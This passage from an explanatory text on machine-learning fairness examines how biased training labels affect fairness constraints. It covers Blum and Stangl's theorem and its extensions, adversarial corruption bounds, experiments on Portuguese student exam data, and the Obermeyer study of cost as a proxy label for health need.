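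Hardt and colleagues warned in 2016 that the measure of the outcome might be biased, and recommended their criteria for finding possible problems rather than for proving a classifier fair. They also showed that the criteria can be ambiguous even when every label is correct. In one of their examples, a score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with the person's group. In the other, the score uses only income, which determines the chance of repayment but differs between groups. The scores, labels and groups have the same statistical relationship in both cases, so any test based only on those three gives the same result, even though many people would object only to the first score.

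Cruz and Hardt's comparison also ranks methods by their agreement with recorded labels. Most of those labels come from people's own survey answers, such as whether they have a job, and are probably more accurate than labels based on arrests or diagnoses. When labels miss many of one group's positives, the model that scores as most accurate could be the one that best reproduces those omissions.

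## When a constraint recovers the true classifier: Blum and Stangl's model

Equal opportunity did not help the clinic's patients with subtle symptoms, because a classifier that missed them all still looked fair on the records. With other kinds of biased data, the same constraint can lead to the classifier that predicts the true outcome most accurately, as Blum and Stangl proved for a simple model of biased records. Their result gives even an employer who cares only about accuracy a reason to impose the constraint. In the hiring examples below, a positive is an applicant who would do the job well, and a positive prediction leads to an offer.

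### The model

An employer has records of past applicants from two groups, A and B, and Group B makes up a share r of all applicants. Each group has a best classifier, the most accurate rule that the features allow, and this rule may differ between the groups. If one rule suited both, the employer could learn it from Group A's records and ignore Group B's. Applicants whom their group's best classifier accepts count as strong, and the others count as weak.

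Blum and Stangl assume that the best classifier accepts the same share p of each group and has the same probability η, below one half, of being wrong about each applicant. An applicant it accepts is therefore truly positive with probability 1 − η, and one it rejects is truly positive with probability η. The true base rate is p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η in both groups.

Group A's records are accurate. Group B's records can go wrong in three ways:

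- Each positive stays in the data with probability β and otherwise disappears.
- Each negative stays with probability β_neg, which is 1 if no negatives disappear.
- Each remaining positive gets a negative label with probability ν.

Positive examples in Group B are removed or mislabeled at random, so a strong positive is as likely to be affected as a weak one.

### An example with missing positives

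Blum and Stangl's example sets both η and β to one third and makes half of Group B strong. Positives disappear, but every remaining label is correct. With 1,800 applicants from Group B, the data change as follows:

| Group B | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, before the loss | 600 | 300 |
| Strong, after the loss | 200 | 300 |
| Weak, before the loss | 300 | 600 |
| Weak, after the loss | 100 | 600 |

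Strong positives originally outnumbered strong negatives by two to one. Of the 900 strong applicants, the data now hold 200 positives and 300 negatives, so rejecting them all produces fewer errors than accepting them all. A classifier trained without a constraint rejects the weak applicants too, so nobody in Group B gets an offer.

The same thing happens whenever β is below η/(1 − η), which is one half here. If the features predicted the outcome perfectly, no strong applicants would be negatives, and the few remaining positives would be enough to learn the right rule.

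Now add 1,800 applicants from Group A, half of them strong. Here is how four rules compare:

| Rule | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Errors against the biased records | Errors against the full, correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier in both groups | 67% | 67% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Best classifier in A, reject all of B | 67% | 0% | 900 | 1,500 |
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 1,800 |
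| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Without a constraint, training produces the second rule. That rule violates equal opportunity, under which an employer who rejects all of Group B must also reject all of Group A. Rejecting everyone would add many recorded errors, because most of Group A's strong applicants are recorded as positives. The best classifier has the fewest recorded errors of any permitted rule, so training with the constraint produces it, and true errors fall from 1,500 to 1,200.

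The outcome depends on the size of Group B. Rejecting strong applicants adds an average of 1/3 of an error for each one in Group A, and removes 1/9 of an error for each one originally in Group B. For the best classifier to win, the total cost in Group A has to exceed the total saving in Group B:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

When η and β are both one third, this condition becomes (1 − r)/3 − r/9 > 0, which holds when r is below 3/4. If Group B outnumbers Group A by more than three to one, equal opportunity leads the employer to reject everyone.

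### The general theorem

When all three kinds of bias are present, the theorem has two conditions:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ(1 − 2ν)] > 0

If both conditions hold, the best classifier has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. The first condition means it beats rejecting everyone, and the second means it beats accepting everyone, which could otherwise have fewer recorded errors if many of Group B's negatives were missing from the data.

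Wrong labels are harder to overcome than missing people. Suppose η is one third. If half of Group B's positives are missing from the data, the constraint works whenever r, Group B's share of the population, is below 1. If those people are instead in the data with negative labels, r must be below one half. But when r is at most one quarter and η is below one third, the constraint works for any amount of bias, as long as Group B still has some recorded positives and some negatives.

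The proof has three steps:

1. The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Its true positive rate is p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η] in both groups. In Group B, the bias multiplies the numbers of strong and weak positives by the same factor, β(1 − ν), which cancels out.
2. The best fair rule does not both reject strong applicants and accept weak ones in the same group. If it did, the employer could undo some of each mistake. With η at one third, two weak applicants include as many positives, on average, as one strong applicant. Rejecting two more weak applicants and accepting one more strong one therefore keeps the true positive rate the same and reduces the number of errors.
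3. With only one kind of mistake left, equal true positive rates force both groups to have the same mistake to the same extent. The number of recorded errors rises or falls in a straight line with that extent, so the minimum is at one end of the line. The only candidates are the best classifier, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone, and the two conditions rule out the last two.

The proof requires the bias to be random within Group B. At the clinic it was not random, because doctors missed only the subtle cases. Real diagnoses may be more like the clinic's than the model's, since Jeong and colleagues found that detection varied widely with a patient's earlier records.

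### Other repairs in the same model

Three other repairs can recover the best classifier in some versions of the model:

| Repair | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Under the conditions above | Under the conditions above | Under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Under the same conditions | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Under the same conditions | No |
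| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. This makes no difference if positives disappear from the data, because the negatives are unchanged. But if positives are mislabelled as negative, those the best classifier accepts are recorded as false positives, and it accepts many of them. Suppose nobody disappears from the example but half of Group B's 900 positives are labelled negative. The best classifier's recorded false positive rate is then 44% in Group B and 33% in Group A, so it violates equalized odds, although its error rates would be equal across the groups if the labels were correct.

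Demographic parity fails when positive examples are missing from the training data, for the same reason as in Favier and colleagues' analysis of selection bias. Here, strong applicants fall from half of Group B's records to 500 out of 1,200, so the best classifier accepts 42% of Group B's records and 50% of Group A's, but demographic parity requires equal rates.

Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity is inadequate for label bias too, but they give no example, and their model implies otherwise. In the analysis by Favier and colleagues, this kind of label bias leaves the features unchanged. Half of each group in the data is still strong, so the best classifier satisfies demographic parity. Under the same two conditions as for equal opportunity, it is also the most accurate rule that does. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*,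 derived conditions for demographic parity that reduce to those two when nobody is missing. In their analysis, demographic parity can work even when positives are missing, because they measure acceptance rates in the original population. To do the same, an employer would need a representative sample of applicants' features, but not their labels.

Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting gives extra weight to Group B's positives until the group's ratio of positives to negatives matches Group A's. When two-thirds of the positives are missing, each remaining one gets a weight of 3, which restores the original proportions exactly. The weight is also 3 when half of the positives are mislabelled as negatives. The strong applicants then have a weighted 900 positives and 600 negatives, and the weak ones have 450 and 750. The classifier therefore makes the right decisions, accepting the strong applicants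 and rejecting the weak ones, even though its scores of 0.60 and 0.38 differ from the true probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

Reweighting can fail if two biases offset each other's effects on the base rate. Suppose that the features perfectly predict the true labels, a quarter of each group are true positives, and Group B has 1,200 applicants. Two-thirds of its 900 true negatives are missing from the data, leaving 300, and half of its 300 true positives are recorded as negatives. The data now contain 150 recorded positives among 600 people, or 25%, the same rate as in Group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But the true positives in Group B now have 150 positive and 150 negative labels, so accepting them produces as many errors on the recorded labels as rejecting them.

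Slightly more of each bias would produce a worse result than a tie. If 60% of the positives had negative labels and 80% of the negatives disappeared, the recorded base rate would still be 25%, but training would reject everyone in Group B. Equal opportunity would recover the best classifier as long as Group B made up less than five-sixths of the population. The employer would not need to know which bias occurred to use equal opportunity, but would need to know it to choose the correct weights.

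### When true base rates differ

The theorem assumes equal true base rates, as in Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" view. Blum and Stangl accept that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite evidence that some offences are about equally common across groups with very different arrest rates.

If the base rates do differ, equal opportunity can rule out the best classifier. Suppose η is one third in both groups, but half of Group A and only a quarter of Group B are strong. The true base rates are 50% and 42%. The best classifier's true positive rates are:

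- Group A: (0.50 × 0.67) / (0.50 × 0.67 + 0.50 × 0.33) = 0.67
- Group B: (0.25 × 0.67) / (0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.33) = 0.40

The best classifier rejects weak applicants, who make up a larger share of Group B's positives, so it accepts a smaller share of positives in Group B than in Group A. It therefore violates equal opportunity even if the records are perfect. With 1,800 people in each group, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity rejects 360 of Group A's 900 strong applicants, which raises total errors from 1,200 to 1,320.

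Training with the constraint may still be better than training without it. If two-thirds of Group B's positives disappear from these data, equal opportunity leads to the same rule, which makes 1,320 true errors. Training without a constraint rejects all of Group B and makes 1,350. But the improvement is small, and it harms strong applicants from Group A.

The outcome also has to be equally predictable in both groups. Suppose half of each group is strong, but the best classifier misclassifies 10% of both strong and weak members in Group A and 30% of both in Group B, perhaps because the features describe Group B less well. Its true positive rates are then 90% and 70%, so it again violates the constraint, even though both base rates are 50%.

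*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory in simulations. Group B made up 20% of the population, η was 0.4, and only positive examples from Group B were dropped from the training data. The researchers trained a logistic regression on three features under equalized odds, using Agarwal and colleagues' grid search, and measured how often it agreed with the best classifier on new data.

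When the theory's assumptions held, the average agreement between the constrained classifier and the best classifier was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, training without the constraint came closer to the best classifier if no more than 20% of Group B's positives were missing. Blum and Stangl's proof assumes unlimited data, so it does not show this disadvantage. In a small data set with mild bias, the constraint may do more harm than the missing positives.

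Akpinar and colleagues then varied the share of Group A that the best classifier accepted, while keeping Group B's share at 50%. They used 30,000 training examples and removed 40% of Group B's positives. When the best classifier accepted 80% of Group A, the constrained classifier agreed with it on only 42% of Group B, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of a student early-warning system, also found that the effect of an equal opportunity constraint depended on differences in base rates. One method kept the gap in true positive rates between women and men within the limit of five percentage points, with both rates above 99%. But false positive rates rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The method failed badly when the researchers applied it to age.

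### Extending the result to other data and classifiers

Blum and Stangl's model has only two kinds of applicant in each group, strong and weak, while real probabilities vary much more. Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem by working out what the bias does to any probability. If someone in Group B has a true probability t of being a positive, then:

recorded probability = (1 − ν)t / [t + (β_neg/β)(1 − t)]

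In the example with missing positives, this lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.40 for strong applicants and from 0.33 to 0.14 for weak ones, but keeps the order of people within the group the same. Sharma and Deshpande use this to show that the most accurate fair classifier on the biased data is equivalent to a threshold on the true probability in each group. Since nobody in Blum and Stangl's model has a true probability between η and 1 − η, any threshold in that range gives the best classifier. The two conditions ensure that both groups' thresholds fall in that range, and Sharma and Deshpande prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

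Their first extension lets the best classifier's chance of error vary from person to person, up to a maximum δ below one half. The same two conditions apply, with δ in place of η. Sharma and Deshpande treat equal base rates and equal shares of strong applicants as enough to give the best classifier equal true positive rates. The example with 90% and 70% shows otherwise, so equal true positive rates must be a separate assumption.

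The second extension covers any distribution of probabilities, but compares the result with a classifier that may decline to decide. The loss is δ for declining and 1 for a wrong decision. The best such classifier declines when a person's true probability is between δ and 1 − δ. If it has equal true positive rates among the people it decides on, and the two conditions hold, equal opportunity on the biased data leads to the same decisions for those people.

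There is no guarantee for anyone else, which, when δ is one third, means everyone whose probability is between one third and two thirds. This could be a large share of the cases in Broward County, where about 60% of defendants with a COMPAS score of seven were arrested again.

So far, the classifier could be any rule. In practice, a developer chooses from a limited family, such as linear rules, and the most accurate member may not be a threshold on the true probability. Sharma and Deshpande's third extension covers any family, provided that true base rates are equal and the most accurate member satisfies equal opportunity and is robust. A robust member remains the most accurate after any small distortion of the probabilities, where the number ε sets the size of the distortion.

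This version tolerates much less of some kinds of bias. It requires β to be between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times β_neg, so positives and negatives must disappear at nearly the same rate. The example in which two-thirds of the positives and none of the negatives disappear would need an ε of at least 2/3, which is not a small distortion. This version is more useful for wrong labels. If ε is 0.05, Group B is 20% of the population and nobody is missing, the constraint can recover the most accurate member even if a quarter of Group B's positives are wrongly labeled negative.

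### Records that an adversary can change

The bias in all these versions is random and follows a fixed pattern. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) studied a worst case in which an adversary controls each record with probability α. The adversary knows the learning algorithm and the rest of the data, and can replace the features, group and label of any record it controls.

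They proved that no learning algorithm is safe in every case, however much data it has. The proof constructs two populations that need different classifiers, and an adversary that makes their records look identical. Since the algorithm cannot tell which population it is dealing with, it must do badly on at least one of them. For demographic parity, if the smaller group is a share s of the population and α is small enough, there are cases in which, with probability at least one half:

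- the error rate is at least α/(1 − α) higher than it could have been
- the gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions is at least α / [2(1 − α)s(1 − s)] larger than it could have been

An adversary who controls 1% of the records can add about 6 percentage points to the gap if the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 26 points if it is 2%. For equal opportunity, the added gap depends on how common the group's positives are. If they make up 1% of the population, the same adversary can add about 50 points to the gap in true positive rates. Konstantinov and Lampert also constructed cases in which the adversary makes the classifier less fair but no less accurate, so testing accuracy would not reveal the problem.

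These results apply to algorithms that must choose a classifier from a fixed family. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, showed that an algorithm can limit the loss of accuracy if it may also decide a small share of people's cases by lottery, ignoring the classifier. They measured this loss against the best fair classifier for the uncorrupted data. Under demographic parity, the loss is at most proportional to α, which is as good as any algorithm can do without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity, it can be proportional to √α. If the constants were both 1, an adversary controlling 1% of the records could reduce accuracy by 1 percentage point in the first case and 10 in the second. Under equalized odds or predictive parity, the loss can be large however small α is. The randomised classifier only has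 to look fair on the corrupted records, so these limits do not apply to the true gap between the groups.

Equal opportunity is less robust to an adversary than demographic parity, although it handles missing positives better in Blum and Stangl's model. The weakness comes from small groups with few positives. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of positives in both groups, and the adversary adds or replaces a few records so that it appears to recognise 100% in the smaller one. Blum and colleagues compare finding those records to finding a needle in a haystack. Raising the larger group's true positive rate to 100% as well may be easier, but it can mean accepting many more of that group's negatives.

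## Testing repairs against unbiased labels: student exam results

Researchers have tested most of the repairs described so far on labels from the same source as the training labels. Such a test counts each corrected label as an error, so a repair can look less accurate the more bias it removes. This may explain part of the accuracy loss measured for fairer classifiers in Broward County. A better test needs two labels for each person, a biased one for training and one close to the truth for testing. In the examples below, a positive is a student who passes an exam, and a positive prediction is good for the student.

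In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan complained that researchers blame biased labels when designing a repair but trust the same labels when testing it. They created artificial data in which the groups were alike, added bias to the training part, and found that fairness and accuracy no longer conflicted when measured on the unbiased part. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also reports some fairness-constrained classifiers that were more accurate than unconstrained ones after training on artificially biased data.

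Artificial bias is easy to control but may be too simple. Flipping labels at random within a group does not reflect how prejudice can depend on a person's other traits. Developers may also build the same assumptions into both the data and the repair, which makes the repair look better than it is.

### Exam results and human guesses

Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, collected labels distorted by human judgement instead. They started from public records of Portuguese secondary school students, which include exam marks in maths or Portuguese and details of home life and study habits. They used the exam results as the fair labels, counting 10 marks out of 20 as a pass. Then they asked people who had not seen the exams to guess the results, expecting these people to underrate boys.

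*Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. The 107 judges came from social media and survey-exchange websites. Each judge saw profiles of four boys and four girls, ranked the students and guessed their marks. Each profile gave a first name and eight facts, such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption.

Before they started, about a third of the judges saw three sample students, two boys with marks of 5 and 10 and a girl with 17. A slightly larger group saw a graph of risk factors that affected boys more than girls. It showed, for example, that more than six absences made boys about 15% more likely to fail and girls only 4%. The remaining judges saw neither.

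In a pilot study, judges marked the same eight profiles, sometimes with the students' sexes swapped. Three profiles got lower marks under a boy's name, and a fourth got about 3 marks less under a boy's name, but only after judges had seen the graph. The evidence that the judges were prejudiced without prompting is modest, because two of the first three differences were barely significant (p = 0.046) and the study tested eight profiles.

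Lenders and Calders turned the main study's rankings into labels by marking each judge's top two students as passing and bottom two as failing. The middle four kept their real results.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Labelled as passing | 76% | 58% |
| Passed, but labelled as failing | 54 of 361 (15%) | 105 of 346 (30%) |
| Failed, but labelled as passing | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

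The gap in pass rates grew from 3.5 percentage points to 18. Some of the wrong labels are unrelated to sex, because the ranking rule fails at least a quarter of the students and only 17% really failed. Even perfect judges would have produced at least 65 wrong labels.

The judges also seem to have held drinking and short study hours against students. Among those with very high alcohol consumption, 16 of the 43 girls and 50 of the 148 boys had passed but were labelled as failing, a slightly larger share of the girls. Part of the bias against boys therefore came from a stereotype about drinkers, which affected more boys because more of them drank heavily.

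The usual test, which scores a classifier against the biased labels, would be badly misleading here. A classifier that predicted every exam result correctly would agree with only 79% of those labels, while one that copied the biased labels would score 100%. The correct classifier's false positive rate would appear to be 52% for girls and 58% for boys.

### Which repairs came closest

Lenders trained classifiers on the biased labels with four repairs and tested them on both the biased and the unbiased labels. The first repair was massaging, and the second was Agarwal and colleagues' game between a learner and a penalty setter. The third, situation testing, compares each person with the most similar people in each group and treats a large difference between the two sets of neighbours as a sign of discrimination. The developer can then remove that bias from the labels before training. The fourth,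 meta-fair, builds its own classifier to maximise accuracy under a fairness constraint.

Situation testing came closest to the exam results, especially with logistic regression, though its success depended on the type of classifier. Meta-fair was reasonably accurate but left a large gap between boys and girls. Massaging and the game, which had looked effective on the biased labels, narrowed the gap but predicted the exam results less accurately than a classifier with no repair. Lenders compares their effect to window dressing, because they passed boys and girls at more equal rates without making sure that the right students passed.

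Lenders does not investigate why massaging failed, but one possible reason is that it keeps the total number of passes fixed, although the biased labels understate both groups' results. Applied to all 856 records, it would promote 38 boys from fail to pass and demote 38 girls from pass to fail. At least 21 of the demotions would be wrong, because only 17 girls had a passing label they had not earned. If massaging chose students at random within each group, 22 of the promotions would be right and 36 of the demotions wrong, so wrong labels would rise from 183 to about 211. Choosing borderline students should produce fewer errors, but it would still fail some girls who passed.

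Legast and colleagues found a similar reversal after adding label bias to Open University records. Two versions of reject option classification seemed to perform poorly on the biased labels but were among the best methods on the original labels. This technique changes a model's least confident predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Label bias in the test data distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not demographic parity. When people were missing from the test data, all the measures were distorted.

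### The ABCFair benchmark

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested ten methods on the student records. Four alter the training data, five change how the model learns and one sets a separate threshold for each group. The researchers applied each method at several strengths to a small neural network and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

As the networks became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured on the biased labels but rose when measured on the exam results. The methods with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on the biased labels also did worse on the exam results, so a developer who relied on the usual test would have favoured the wrong methods.

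The usual trade-off did appear in a much larger census data set, where the task was to predict which of 1.1 million people had public health insurance. Without a repair, a network was 78.8% accurate. Defrance and colleagues then required the share of positive predictions in each sex, each age group and each race to be within 10% of the overall share. Only two methods could meet this limit. Group thresholds were 77.5% accurate, and Agarwal and colleagues' game was 49.6%. Biased labels are unlikely to explain these losses, because Defrance and colleagues think the census answers contain no label bias.

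Even when a classifier is trained on biased labels, making it fairer does not always make it more accurate. Both student studies tested the game, and in Lenders' test it lowered accuracy on the exam results. The two studies used different classifiers, and Defrance and colleagues also treated parents' education as a protected trait, so the results are hard to compare directly.

On the student data, a repair could also gain both accuracy and fairness by passing more students, without getting any better at telling who had passed the exam. About 83% of the students passed, but only 67% have a passing label. A classifier that passed everyone would be right about 83% of the exam results, with no gap between boys and girls.

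### Writing the bias down as a program

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) instead have the developer specify how the labels became biased. The developer does this in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with a given probability. For example, the developer might write a rule that 30% of boys who pass are recorded as failing.

A neural network estimates each student's true probability of passing, t. The program converts t into the probability of a passing label in the biased data, using the same formula for label bias as Favier and colleagues. In the formula, u is the share of a group's passing students who are labelled as failing, and v is the share of its failing students who are labelled as passing. Training adjusts the network until the program's output fits the recorded labels. The developer then discards the program and uses the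 network's estimate of t to make predictions.

In the table above, u is 0.30 and v is 0.09 for boys, and u is 0.15 and v is 0.25 for girls. Suppose 51% of boys and 67% of girls with the same habits have a passing label. An ordinary network with the students' sex as an input would learn those two figures. With the program, a single estimate of t = 0.70 fits both groups.

Adriaensen and colleagues used the student data to compare their method with massaging, group thresholds and deletion of the group column. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. Their method had the highest F1 of the four when scored on the exam results, and its gap between boys and girls was close to the real one. The other three had seemed better when scored on the biased labels.

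The comparison was not quite even, because Adriaensen and colleagues used the exam results to estimate u and v, while the other methods did not have access to those results. Their method still did worse than a network trained directly on the exam results. They suspect the data contain biases the program left out. The judges' apparent view of drinkers could be one, since errors in the program depend only on a student's sex and real result.

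Simplifying the program improved F1, both with the assumption that no failing student was labelled as passing and with the assumption that girls' labels were all correct. This may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys failed, which is too few to estimate v well.

They also used the method on photographs of celebrities, labeled for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Training on a cleaned version of these labels improved F1 by about 10%, and the method achieved part of that gain using the original labels. It did better when the program linked the errors to three other attributes, such as smiling, than when it linked them to only one.

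### What happens if the program is wrong

To test how a wrong program affects the results, Adriaensen and colleagues generated artificial data with a label bias of 30% and varied the bias assumed in the program. Accuracy was highest at the correct 30%. Small errors made little difference, but larger ones reduced accuracy and moved the gap between groups away from its true size. With the correct program, the method preserved the real difference between the groups, whereas the three rival repairs wrongly removed it.

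As with the clinic's detection rates and base rates, the recorded labels alone cannot determine u, v and t together, so the developer has to take u and v from other research or from a sample with checked labels. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate how many checked cases are enough:

n = ln(2 / (1 − confidence)) / (2 × error²)

Estimating u for boys to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 184 boys who are known to have passed. A margin of 5 points requires four times as many. Estimating v requires boys who failed, and by the same formula, the 82 in the data are only enough to guarantee a margin of about 15 points.

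### How far the student data can be trusted

Lenders, Defrance and colleagues, and Adriaensen and colleagues all used the same 856 records in their tests on student data. Lenders split the records into ten parts for testing, so each part had about 86 records, including only about eight from boys who had failed. Some students may appear twice, once for each subject, so a test could include a student whose other record was in the training data.

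The experiment produced the bias partly by design. Most of the judges had just seen evidence that boys do worse, and none of them knew the students. Teachers or employers who know the person they are assessing might make fewer errors, or different ones. The judges' errors are still more realistic than randomly flipped labels, because they reflect beliefs about students' drinking and studying as well as their sex.

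The exam results may be biased too. Lenders considers them fair because every student had a chance to sit the exam, whereas a rejected loan applicant never gets the chance to repay. Teachers also usually mark to set criteria, and boys and girls passed at similar rates. But the marking could still be unfair despite the similar pass rates, since a teacher who thinks boys are lazy could mark them down. Legast and colleagues, who used some of the same records, suggest that the girls' small lead may be historical bias, and Defrance and colleagues assume that some bias remains in the exam results. Some students may also have had private lessons or more help at home. The exam results do not correct for these advantages, so Lenders advises against using the data to test repairs meant to correct for them.

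## Health spending as a measure of illness: replacing the label

The student experiments used exam results only to test classifiers trained on biased labels. A developer who has a better label can also train on it. The best-known example comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to score patients and choose who enters "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, so a high score is good for the patient.

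Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool they studied uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. The recorded label Y is therefore cost, which stands in for the true outcome Y*, the patient's need for care.

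### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues used other research to calculate that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and that the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference.

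They then simulated selection without this gap. They swapped white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but a new model could not be expected to reach the same figure, because the simulation used patients' health in the year being predicted, which nobody knows when selecting them.

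### Accurate for cost, biased for need

The tool's scores were roughly calibrated for cost, predicting it about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Even insured patients may struggle to get care because they lack transport or can't leave work or children. Relationships with doctors may matter too. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

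A simple example shows how a score can be right about cost and wrong about need. Suppose that:

cost = spending per condition × number of conditions

Suppose spending per condition is $2,000 in Group 1 and $1,500 in Group 2. A model that predicts cost perfectly would give the same score, $6,000, to a Group 1 patient with three conditions and a Group 2 patient with four. Spending per condition plays the same role here as the detection rate did in the clinic's files. A more accurate cost model would reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

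Comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not reveal this problem. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

Demographic parity would have worsened the tool's bias against Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same scores. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the patients above the cutoff, so the tool already selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Equal selection rates would have cut their share of those selected to about 12%.

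### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their labels. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

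| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but almost as much of the avoidable spending. Avoidable spending matters here because care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have little reason to prefer total costs as the label.

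Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same data, features and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

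This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the measured gap. The test slightly favors the remedy, though, because the new label included health and the test also measured health, by counting conditions. The features may explain part of the remaining gap, since they still included past costs, and low spending in earlier years could lower a sick patient's score.

### Testing a label before training

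In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat the choice of a label as a measurement problem, a kind of problem social scientists have long studied. They distinguish a construct, such as need for care, from its operationalisation, the quantity that is recorded, such as spending. They recommend testing a measure's reliability and validity before using it.

A reliable measure gives similar results when the construct has not changed. One model for rating teachers failed this test when it gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

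Validity means that the measure captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of it, and spending does well on the most superficial one, face validity, because sicker patients usually do cost more. It does worse on several others:

- Content validity: does the measure capture the construct and nothing else? Spending depends on access to care as well as on health. A developer could notice this without any data.
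- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures that are already well tested? Agreement with a poor measure gives false security. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of another tool that also predicts arrests.
- Discriminant validity: does it pick up something else, such as race, more than it should? Jacobs and Wallach consider 18% a suspiciously low share of Black patients, given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average.
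- Predictive validity: does it predict related facts that were not used to construct it? Black and white patients with equal predicted costs should have been equally healthy, and they weren't.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the measure? Here, sicker patients lost places to healthier ones.

The share of Black patients would have been a weak warning on its own, because it was higher than their share of the hospital's patients. Comparing health at equal cost is much more informative. A developer could have grouped past patients by number of conditions, compared their spending by race and found the $1,801 difference before training a model.

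Such tests only make sense once the developer has decided what the programme is for. If its only aim were to find expensive patients, cost would be the right label. If the aim is to help the patients who will benefit most, the number of conditions is not ideal either, because the sickest patients may not gain the most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues note that identifying those who would benefit requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient.

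A label that is closer to the aim can also introduce a new bias. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes this concern about lung cancer screening. Some models predict who will get cancer, and another predicts how many years of life screening would add. Added years seem closer to the benefit of screening, but Black Americans live shorter lives on average, partly because of differences in income and where they live. A model that predicts added years could therefore give Black patients lower priority for reasons unrelated to how well screening works.

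### Diagnoses also depend on care

A count of chronic conditions relies on diagnosis codes, so it may miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. If Black patients were underdiagnosed, the original gap in health was larger than Obermeyer and colleagues measured, and a model trained on diagnoses would leave some of that gap in place.

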